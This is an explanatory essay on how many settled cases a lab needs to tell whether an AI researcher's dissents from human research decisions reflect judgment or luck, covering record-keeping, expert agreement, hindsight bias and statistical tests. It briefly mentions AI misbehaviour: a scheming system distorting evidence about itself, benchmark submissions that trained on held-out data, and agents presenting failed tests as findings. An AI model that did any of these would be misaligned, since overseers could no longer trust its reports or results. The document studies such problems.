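# Sample size and slow feedback in judging whether an AI researcher's dissent was right

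## What an AI researcher's dissent is and why its record matters

AI companies now use their own AI systems for much of the research into building new ones. People still decide which lines of work to start, continue and drop, and sometimes the system doing the work disagrees. An AI researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments under human direction. A dissent is such a system's recorded objection to a human's decision about research, together with the alternative the system prefers. A laboratory that receives many dissents has to decide how much weight to give them, and an obvious guide is how often the system's earlier dissents proved right. But a run of good calls can come from good judgment or from luck, and it is hard to tell which from a small number of cases.

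In an invented case, a team wants to know whether removing certain documents from a language model's training data makes the model less prone to confident false answers. An AI researcher has spent two weeks training small models on the filtered data, and no comparison has shown a difference. The team's lead tells it to stop and spend the remaining computing time on another method. The AI researcher objects that small models are too weak to show whether the filtering works. It asks for one more comparison, on a model ten times larger, which would use a fifth of the remaining computing time. The lead is not persuaded, and the work on filtering stops.

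The objection counts as a dissent because the system opposes a specific decision and says what it would do instead. A remark that the lead tends to give up too early would not count, because nobody could later tell what the system had recommended.

Suppose this AI researcher raises 20 dissents a month, or 240 a year. A few are as important as the one about filtering, but most concern smaller things, such as whether to rerun a noisy evaluation or stop a training run early. Twenty is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and a real research group might see far more or far fewer.

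### How much of the research AI systems do

The laboratories' own figures for 2026 show that AI systems carry out a large share of the research but set little of its direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May. It also describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

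In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no measured area of the work at AL5.

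OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. It claims that the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

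OpenAI reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully over six months involved at least one human intervention. Not every intervention is a change of direction, and an agent may accept a change of direction without complaint, but these interventions evidently create many occasions for dissent. Anthropic lists the ability to tell when an approach is a dead end among the remaining human strengths, and this is what the lead and the AI researcher disagree about in the filtering case.

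These figures are self-reported, and some depend on AI systems rating the work of AI systems. Anthropic acknowledges that risk in its index, along with the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that its survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice.

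The one outside check comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Readers have to take a good deal of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The division of labour is better supported than any of the percentages, since both laboratories and METR describe it in much the same way.

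### Why past results stand in for the argument

The natural way to judge a dissent is to assess its argument. The lead in the filtering case did this from a summary, while the AI researcher had run the comparisons and gone through the logs. To check its claim about small models properly, the lead would have had to repeat a fair part of that work, and this was one of 20 dissents that month. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As such systems do more of the work, the people overruling them will have seen less of it.

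More time would not always show whether a dissent was right. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. "Normal science" takes more judgment about whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts anything new. In "conceptual research" there is no experiment or formal proof to rely on, so people have to think the matter through, and Carlsmith considers humanity's track record at this much weaker. A dissent about a training setting is close to number-go-up work, while a dissent about whether a test measures honesty at all is closer to conceptual research. An experiment could answer the filtering dissent, which would make it easier to judge, but the dispute is over whether to run that experiment.

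Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. The lead evaluates an output when reading the AI researcher's argument, and evaluates the process when looking up how the researcher's earlier objections fared. Similarly, a patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning might ask how the surgeon's previous operations went. Most real evaluation mixes both, and a laboratory has no reason to stop reading arguments once it has a record of past objections.

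A record lists all of one AI researcher's dissents and the verdict on each. A verdict is a later finding that the dissent was right, that the human's decision was right, or that the case remains undecided. People can use cases that someone could check to judge one that nobody can check yet, but only as far as the cases resemble each other. An AI researcher with an excellent record on training settings may be a poor guide to which problems matter. Carlsmith raises a more serious worry about AI systems that scheme, meaning that they work towards power without their developers' knowledge. Such a system might deliberately distort the evidence about how it will behave in other situations, so people who suspected a system of scheming would have to interpret its good record in an entirely different way.

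A laboratory might respond modestly to a good record, by letting the AI researcher spend a small budget on its preferred alternatives or by requiring a lead who overrules it to give reasons. It might also go much further and let the AI researcher's choice stand. In each case, the laboratory can err by ignoring an AI researcher whose objections would have saved months of work, or by giving influence over the direction of research to one that has merely been lucky.

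### Three questions about one dissent

Suppose that six months later another team trains the larger model on the filtered data for its own reasons, and the effect appears. The soundness of the dissent, its outcome and the AI researcher's general skill are separate things, so this result alone doesn't show that the researcher has good judgment.

Whether a dissent was sound depends on what was known at the time. Suppose the larger comparison would have taken 1,000 hours of computing, a positive result would have saved 10,000 hours elsewhere, and a fair reading of the evidence gave a positive result a 3 in 10 chance. The expected saving is 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 hours, which is more than the 1,000 hours the comparison would have taken, so the AI researcher was right to press for it even though it would probably have saved nothing.

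The outcome is what then happened with the larger model. If the fair estimate had been 1 in 100, the expected saving would have been only 100 hours, and the dissent would have been a poor one even though the effect appeared six months later. Psychologists call judging decisions by their results outcome bias. It is hard to design an evaluation that avoids it. In Anthropic's comparison of next steps proposed by models and by its researchers, for example, the AI judge could see how each session had turned out.

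Skill is a property of the researcher over many decisions, and the laboratory most wants to know about it because it bears on the next dissent. One good outcome is only weak evidence of skill. Suppose the laboratory thinks it equally likely that the AI researcher wins 70% or 50% of its disputes. A single win multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, which raises the laboratory's confidence in that figure from 50% to about 58%. Evidence of soundness would often be more informative, but judging soundness requires assessing the argument on its merits, and the laboratory turned to the record because it often could not do that. It therefore mostly has to infer skill from outcomes, which takes many of them.

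### What a test can get wrong

The laboratory needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how good a record must be before it credits the AI researcher with judgment. A coin test shows how such a rule can fail. A tester has a coin that is either fair or loaded to land heads 70% of the time, and calls it loaded if at least 8 of 10 tosses come up heads.

A fair coin passes this ten-toss test about 5.5% of the time. This is the test's false-positive rate, which for dissents is the chance that an AI researcher with no good judgment passes by luck. A coin weighted to land heads 70% of the time passes about 38% of the time, so the test misses it more often than it catches it. That 38% is the test's power, the chance of detecting a given level of good judgment when it exists.

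| Rule for calling the coin loaded | False-positive rate (fair coin passes) | Power (70% coin passes) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 heads in 10 | 17% | 65% |
| At least 8 heads in 10 | 5.5% | 38% |
| At least 9 heads in 10 | 1.1% | 15% |
| At least 60 heads in 100 | 3% | 99% |

With 10 tosses, a stricter rule for calling a coin loaded lowers both the false-positive rate and the power, which is the chance of detecting a loaded coin. Only more tosses can lower the false-positive rate and raise the power. Power also depends on how heavily the coin is loaded, so a figure for power means little without the size of the effect. A rule that requires at least 8 heads has 93% power for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but only 10% for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

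Half is a convenient baseline for the share of dissents that prove right, though it slightly overstates what luck would achieve. If the human leads make the right call in seven disputes out of ten, an AI researcher that objected at random would be right in only three. One that was right in half would be choosing its objections with some care, but it would be no better a guide than the people it disagreed with. A laboratory considering whether to defer to it needs to know at least whether it does better than that.

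The false-positive rate can be very different from the chance that an AI researcher that passed was merely lucky, though people tend to treat them as the same. Suppose that out of 100 AI researchers, 10 win 70% of their disputes and 90 win half. Under the 8-in-10 rule, about 5 of the 90 pass by luck and about 4 of the 10 pass on merit. More than half of those that pass have no edge over the humans, even though the false-positive rate is only 5.5%.

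Real dissents are harder to work with than coin tosses. Anyone can toss a coin a thousand times in an afternoon, but the AI researcher in the example raises 20 dissents a month, and only some of them ever receive a verdict for one side. Unlike the result of a coin toss, a verdict on research can be wrong, and often there is none because nobody runs the alternative after the human decides. One dissent in several hundred may also be worth more than all the others together, which a count of wins would hardly show. The filtering dissent took six months to resolve, and by then the laboratory may well have replaced the AI researcher that raised it with a newer model.

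## Recording a dissent and settling who was right

People's memories of a dispute change over six months. The lead in the filtering case may come to believe the larger model had always seemed worth a try. Unless someone wrote down what each side proposed and expected, whoever judges the case will have to reconstruct the dispute already knowing how it ended.

### What to write down at the time

An entry for a dissent needs both options, the outcome that would decide between them, the date when the dissent will be judged, the probability each side gives that outcome, the stakes, and the conditions under which the case stays undecided. A complete entry for the filtering dissent might look like this.

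| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | On 1 March the lead stops the work on filtering. |
| Human's option | Spend the remaining 5,000 hours of computing on the other method. |
| AI researcher's option | Spend 1,000 of those hours on one more comparison of filtered and unfiltered data, with a model ten times larger. |
| Deciding outcome | The share of confident false answers that the larger model gives on a fixed set of 5,000 questions. The dissent was right if filtering lowers this share by at least 3 percentage points. The lead was right if filtering lowers it by less than 1 point or not at all. |
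| Date of judgment | 30 September |
| Probability of a reduction of at least 3 points | AI researcher 30%, lead 5% |
| Stakes | The comparison costs 1,000 hours. A reduction of at least 3 points would save about 10,000 hours elsewhere. |
| Undecided if | Nobody has run the comparison by 30 September, the reduction is at least 1 point but less than 3, or the two models differ in more than the filtering. |

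Someone who took no part in the dispute should be able to look up the deciding outcome. If the entry's only criterion were "filtering turns out to be promising", the two sides would argue in September over whether it had been met. Differences between 1 and 3 points are left undecided because they could easily come from chance, and forcing a verdict on them would add errors to the record.

The comparison is worth running if the chance of success is above 1,000/10,000, or 10%. The two sides each chose sensibly given their own estimates, so they disagree about whether the chance is above or below 10%.

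The probabilities also determine how much a single result should count. A reduction of at least 3 points is six times as likely on the AI researcher's estimate as on the lead's (0.30/0.05). A smaller reduction, or none, is only about 1.4 times as likely on the lead's estimate as on the AI researcher's (0.95/0.70). A plain count of verdicts would weight a win for either side equally. It would also be unfair to an AI researcher that raises many long shots, because most of those experiments will fail even if its 30% estimates are exactly right.

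The laboratory should keep a copy of the argument and the evidence as they stood on 1 March, so that anyone who later judges the dissent can see what both sides could have known. It should also record every dissent, including the dull ones, because a record of only the cases people remember will consist mostly of those with striking endings. If each entry takes ten minutes, 20 a month take a little over three hours.

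Some disputes, such as whether a test measures honesty at all, have no measurable outcome. For these, the entry can name the people whose opinion will settle the matter and state the exact question they will answer. Both sides should agree to this before any of those people has given an opinion.

### Where a verdict can come from

Four sources of a verdict are available, and the cheap ones leave out the most.

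| Source of the verdict | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured results after both options are run | Computing and staff time for both options | Benefits that the chosen measure leaves out or that appear later |
| A measured result for one option | Little beyond work already under way | How the other option would have done |
| Expert opinion | From minutes to days of expert time per case | Mistakes that the experts share |
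| A judge who sees how things ended | Very little | What was reasonable to believe at the time |

Running both options gives the clearest verdict if both get the same resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how to set up such a comparison, although it compares researchers rather than the two sides of a dispute. AI models and 24 human experts received the same eight research problems. Each participant could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, within a 120-hour period. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote all the code without being told whether it was working for a human or a model. A script then scored the final result on data the participant had never seen.

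The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, so the finding may not carry over to slower or vaguer research. Measured results also need to be checked for cheating. An AI auditor looked for scores obtained in forbidden ways, and people then confirmed its findings. It found none in the final submissions of the current frontier models, but the most common offence among the invalid submissions was training on data reserved for checking.

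Some safety research can be treated the same way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception and sycophancy. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods of their own.

Running both options in a real dissent would give the laboratory more settled cases, but it means spending resources on the option the human has just rejected. More often, only the human's option goes ahead. If the lead's other method then fails, the choice was disappointing, but the filtering might have failed too. Even the other team's later result with the larger model does not show how much worse the lead's method would have done with 4,000 hours of computing instead of 5,000. The entry avoids this problem by tying the verdict to one claim that a single experiment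 can check.

If nobody tries an overruled proposal, there is no direct way to determine whether the proposal was right. The laboratory can only ask for opinions or leave the case undecided.

A change of course, such as the laboratory taking up filtering a year later, does not settle who was right. People can adopt a method because it is fashionable, or drop a good one for lack of staff. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents anticipate the research that a human community goes on to do, comes with the same caution. A close match does not imply better research, and a proposal that the community ignored may still have been valuable. However, experts who rated proposals blind found the AI proposals without a match less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers without one.

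### How far experts agree

Expert opinion is the obvious fallback when nobody has run the experiment, but experts judging the same research often disagree. The best recent evidence on this comes from AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published by Anthropic in August, tests whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton first had to check whether the researchers agreed with each other.

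An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. For each question, four of the researchers each scored all three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Before discussion, counting preferences held with any level of confidence, they agreed in 53% of 370 comparisons, barely better than chance. After discussion, counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, they agreed in 68% of 65 comparisons.

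The rise to 68% needed both discussion and strong confidence. Agreement was 49% after discussion across all levels of confidence, and 59% before discussion when confidence was strong. Reaching 68% also meant setting aside more than four-fifths of the comparisons. That figure is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way even if the 65 comparisons were independent.

The discussions also showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Experiments could settle many of the disputes about facts, but they can't determine how much novelty is worth.

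To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and a single researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred answers in 77% of the 85 pairs without ties. Counting only researchers who had scored both proposals in a pair raised agreement to 83% but left only 50 pairs.

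The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred answers 60% of the time. The other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The models fell short partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

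All of these percentages measure agreement with experts, not whether the research worked, because the preferred answers came from researchers' scores rather than from running the proposals. A model would lose marks for correctly predicting that a proposal the experts liked would fail.

Agreement between experts gives a rough ceiling on verdict accuracy, the chance that a verdict names the side that was right. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and two experts each pick it 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So the 68% agreement in *TASTE* fits experts who are right 80% of the time. People trained in the same field probably share some mistakes, in which case the same agreement would mean they are right less than 80% of the time. Under the original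 assumptions, the 53% agreement that Baig and colleagues found before discussion corresponds to about 62% accuracy. Verdicts that are wrong that often would greatly increase the number of cases a laboratory needs.

The researchers also worked fast, with 90 minutes to review 15 proposals individually and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time for a considered opinion. Even at that pace, having four researchers review the whole set takes about 90 hours of expert time in total.

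An AI researcher can look better or worse than its human colleagues depending on whether disputes are settled by measurement or by expert opinion. The best model on *TasteVal*, which uses measured results, beat the experts, while the best model on *TASTE*, which uses expert preferences, fell well short of them. The two benchmarks tested different skills and had different best models, so this does not show that the experts in *TASTE* were mistaken. But a laboratory that settled easy disputes by measurement and hard ones by opinion could not treat the two sets of verdicts as interchangeable.

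### When the experts know the question best

Opinions should improve with more time and deeper knowledge, and the graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had a lot of both. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each question and write a paper. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

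They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but their judgment was poor. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when they saw no effect, and presented the failures as findings. The AI researcher in the filtering case accuses the lead of much the same mistake. Since these agents made it too, there is reason not to assume that AI systems are better than people at knowing when evidence is too weak.

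These verdicts are opinions about two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The two reviewers whom Kirgis and colleagues quote, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, also coauthored the evaluation. A lead asked to judge a dissent six months after overruling it would be in a similar position, knowing the question best but having the most to lose if the dissent was right. The low grades are still fairly convincing, because the faults were basic and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of them too. A repeat of one case with a different model also had similar problems. In a closer case, this kind of bias could easily decide the verdict.

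Using strangers as reviewers removes the personal stake but makes the verdict noisy again. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

### Judging when the ending is known

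Often the easiest way to judge whether a dissent was right is to ask someone to look back over the case and give an opinion. That person usually knows the result, and psychologists have identified two ways this knowledge distorts judgment. Outcome bias is letting the result affect how one judges a decision, even when it adds no information about that decision. Hindsight bias is believing, after learning the result, that it was more predictable than it was.

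Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that students rated the same medical decisions higher when they turned out well. They had 20 students read 15 short cases and rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Some of the cases were identical except for the ending. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but has an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

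The researchers questioned the last eight students afterwards, and seven said that outcomes should not count, even though all seven had shown the bias. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the effect again.

Baron and Hershey also tested gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had known something extra. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the rejected option also affected ratings. When he took the $200, people rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, the lead's decision to stop the filtering work will look worse once another team finds an effect, even if 5% was a fair estimate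 in March.

Outcomes are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is informative when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn the odds in similar cases from a series of outcomes. A record of dissents depends on this kind of learning. But when the judge already has all the evidence that was available at the time, it is a mistake to let the result influence a judgment of whether one dissent was sound.

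*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. People read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were also told how the event had ended, but each was told a different ending, so most of these people were misinformed. People who were not told an ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% for those told that the British had won. In all 24 comparisons, across several events and groups of readers, people who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

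In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Fischhoff and Beyth likewise found that people generally could not tell how much knowing the outcome had changed their judgment. The effect is well known, but its size is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failures.

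Memory can shift in the same direction. MediaCat's *I knew it all along* describes how Fischhoff asked people for the odds of various events during President Nixon's trip to China. After the trip, they remembered having given higher odds to the events that had happened. The simple remedy is to write down probabilities beforehand, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic. Without the survey, some of them might well have remembered expecting what happened.

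### What blind judging can do

Both biases persist even when a judge is asked to ignore the result, so the laboratory has to keep the result from the judge. To prevent outcome bias, the judge reads the entry and the evidence from 1 March and rates whether the larger comparison was worth its cost without knowing whether filtering worked, so a lucky success cannot raise the rating. To prevent hindsight bias, the judge also writes down a probability that filtering would work before learning the result. If an independent judge says 25%, the AI researcher's 30% looks reasonable and the lead's 5% looks too low, whatever the result.

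The laboratory can also hide who proposed what from the judges. This doesn't hide the result from them, but it guards against a bias towards humans or AI systems, which the reviewers in the Kirgis study could have had. Someone would have to rewrite both arguments in a similar style, since the AI researcher's prose might reveal which argument it wrote.

Knowledge of the outcome can bias a test through the choice of cases. In June, Anthropic tested next steps proposed by Claude and by its researchers, and according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, it picked moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Someone had to know how the sessions went to find those moments, and a model that disagrees with the human at such points has an advantage. Such a test can show whether a model would have avoided known mistakes, but not how often it would have objected to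 decisions that were right.

For the AI researcher with 20 dissents a month, the laboratory could draw a few entries at random and send them to an outside judge within a week, when there is usually no result yet to hide from the judge. The judge rates only how sound each dissent was, so the laboratory should keep both that rating and the eventual verdict on whether the dissent was right. The record can then show that a dissent was sound but wrong, or poor but right, and people can later see whether they have been rewarding soundness or correctness.

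## How many settled dissents separate judgment from luck

Suppose the laboratory has a record in which every verdict is correct and the dissents are independent of one another. Real records don't fully meet either condition, so the numbers below are close to a best case.

If all 20 dissents in a month are settled for one side or the other and the AI researcher wins 12, the result could easily be luck. An AI researcher with a true win rate of 50% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the laboratory would have to require at least 15 wins. That test would usually detect outstanding judgment but miss smaller advantages over chance. An AI researcher with a true win rate of 80% would pass 80% of the time, while one with a 70% rate would pass 42% of the time and one with a 60% rate would pass 13% of the time.

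### Testing a win rate against one half

The number of cases the laboratory needs depends on the errors it will tolerate and the win rate it wants to detect. The figures here are for a test that detects only win rates above one half, with the conventional false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80%.

With n settled dissents and a true win rate of p, the observed win rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and when n is large its distribution closely follows the bell-shaped normal curve. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, uses the same approximation for testing the share of defective items in a manufacturing process. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The pass mark must therefore be 1.645 standard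 deviations above 50% and 0.842 standard deviations below the win rate the laboratory hopes to detect.

For a win rate of 60%, the distance between the two centres is 0.10. A single case has a standard deviation of 0.50 when the win rate is 50% and 0.49 when it is 60%, so

0.10 = (1.645 × 0.50 + 0.842 × 0.49) / √n = 1.235 / √n

This makes √n about 12.35 and n about 153. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

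| True win rate | Settled dissents needed | Wins needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 616 | 329 (53%) |
| 60% | about 153 | 87 (57%) |
| 70% | about 37 | 24 (65%) |
| 80% | about 15 | 11 (73%) |

Halving the edge over 50% roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the scatter shrinks only with the square root of that number. Tightening the error rates adds fewer cases. For a 60% win rate, raising the power to 90% increases the number from 153 to about 210, and cutting the false-positive rate to 1% instead increases it to about 248.

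The approximation slightly understates how many cases are needed when the record is small. With 15 cases and a pass mark of 11 wins, luck alone produces a pass 5.9% of the time, which is over the limit. An exact calculation requires 18 cases and 13 wins. The difference hardly matters for the larger numbers, which are the ones that cause problems.

### When one half is the wrong comparison

One half is the right benchmark for the share of a researcher's dissents that proved correct when the laboratory is deciding whose side to take in a dispute and either mistake would do about as much harm. Other decisions need other benchmarks, which can greatly change the number of settled dissents required.

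| What the laboratory wants to know | Compare with | True win rate | Settled dissents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objections better than random ones, if the leads are right in 70% of all their decisions? | 30% | 50% | about 35 |
| Is the AI researcher a better guide than the leads? | 50% | 70% | about 37 |
| Is it better by enough to justify the disruption of reversing a decision, if that takes a 60% win rate? | 60% | 70% | about 142 |
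| Are its long shots worth trying, if each would repay its cost tenfold? | 10% | 30% | about 20 |

The AI researcher in the first row wins only half its disputes, but random objections would win far fewer. A laboratory could therefore reasonably read the researcher's objections more carefully without ever deferring to them.

Dissents like the filtering one belong in the last row. That comparison was worth running if its chance of success was above 10%, so an AI researcher that won 30% of such disputes would be very useful, but it would almost always fail a test against a 50% win rate. The payoffs of real dissents vary in size, so no single comparison rate suits them all.

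### Why a good researcher wins so few disputes

A win rate of 80% is hard to reach even for an AI researcher that makes the right call 80% of the time, because the win rate counts only disputes, and the other person in each dispute is also usually right.

Suppose every decision is a choice between two options. The AI researcher picks the better one 80% of the time and the human lead 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the AI researcher is right in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of decisions, and only the lead is right in 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%. They therefore disagree in 35% of decisions, and the AI researcher is right in 20/35, or 57%, of those disagreements.

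Detecting a 57% win rate takes about 301 settled dissents. Dissents occur in only 35% of decisions, so collecting that many takes about 860 decisions. By the same approximation, 15 ordinary decisions with known answers would be enough to show that an AI researcher with 80% accuracy does better than chance.

The difference arises because disputes leave out every decision that both sides got right. Those decisions make up 60% of the total and include most of the AI researcher's correct calls. The AI researcher's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the lead's are 3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 4 to 3 that the AI researcher is right in a dispute.

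| AI researcher's accuracy | Lead's accuracy | Decisions in dispute | AI researcher's win rate | Settled dissents needed | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 35% | 57% | 301 | 860 |
| 85% | 75% | 32.5% | 65% | 64 | about 195 |
| 90% | 75% | 30% | 75% | 23 | about 75 |

An AI researcher would therefore have to be far better than the lead for a small record to show the difference. A five-point advantage in accuracy is still worth having. With 240 dissents a year, a 57% win rate means about 17 more correct calls than a 50% win rate.

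The calculation assumes that an AI researcher dissents whenever it disagrees. One that dissented only when confident would probably dissent less often and win a larger share of its dissents. Comparing two AI researchers by win rate alone would then partly measure how readily each one dissents.

### McNemar's test and shared mistakes

McNemar's test is a standard statistical method for comparing two decision-makers on the same cases. It discards cases where both were right or both were wrong, then checks whether the rest split more unevenly than fair coin flips would be expected to.

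*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, compares two methods on the same 20 problems. Both succeed on 7 and both fail on 4. Of the other nine, the new method alone solves eight and the old method alone solves one. If each of those nine results were a fair coin flip, the new method would do at least this well in 10 of 512 equally likely sequences, or about 2% of the time. Counting equally lopsided splits in either direction doubles this to about 4%. The test leaves out the 11 problems on which both methods had the same result.

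Testing a researcher's win rate in dissents against one half is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two sides disagreed. The laboratory therefore doesn't need verdicts for this test on decisions that both sides supported. Without those verdicts, however, it can't tell how accurate either side is overall. A 57% win rate is consistent with accuracies of 80% for the researcher and 75% for the laboratory, or 57% and 50%.

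In practice, the lead's errors and the AI researcher's are unlikely to be independent, because the two see much of the same evidence and will both tend to get the easy decisions right and the hard ones wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports a similar pattern in AI models, whose scores on the same test questions usually rise and fall together, even when the models are unrelated. This correlation makes the difference between two models easier to measure.

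The size of the benefit follows from a formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). If two decision-makers have accuracies a and h, and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference on a single case is

a(1 − a) + h(1 − h) − 2ρ√(a(1 − a)h(1 − h))

With accuracies of 80% and 75% and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the two sides disagree in about 18% of decisions, compared with 35% if their errors are independent. The AI researcher is still five percentage points more accurate overall, so it must win about 64% of these fewer disputes. The laboratory then needs about 76 settled dissents, or 425 decisions, compared with 301 dissents, or 860 decisions, with independent errors.

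The correlation can't go above 0.87 with these accuracies. At that point the AI researcher is wrong only where the lead is also wrong, so it wins every dispute, but the two disagree on only one decision in 20. A laboratory should therefore find out how often the two sides disagree before choosing the number of cases for its test.

It should also use a formula made for paired comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics* reports that a shortcut based on a calculator for unpaired samples gives only about half the required sample size when the two accuracies are close. Close comparisons are common. In one set of 40 model pairs that the paper took from a public leaderboard, 17 differed by five percentage points or less.

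### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Collecting all 153 planned verdicts wastes effort if the first 60 already make the answer clear. Wald (1945) showed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* how to check the results after every case while still controlling the error rates.

To test a 60% win rate against 50%, the laboratory keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. It multiplies the ratio by each result's probability at a 60% win rate divided by its probability at 50%, which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for a win and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for a loss. After 12 wins and 6 losses, the ratio is 1.2¹² × 0.8⁶, or about 2.3. These results are therefore about 2.3 times as likely from an AI researcher with a 60% win rate as from one with a 50% win rate.

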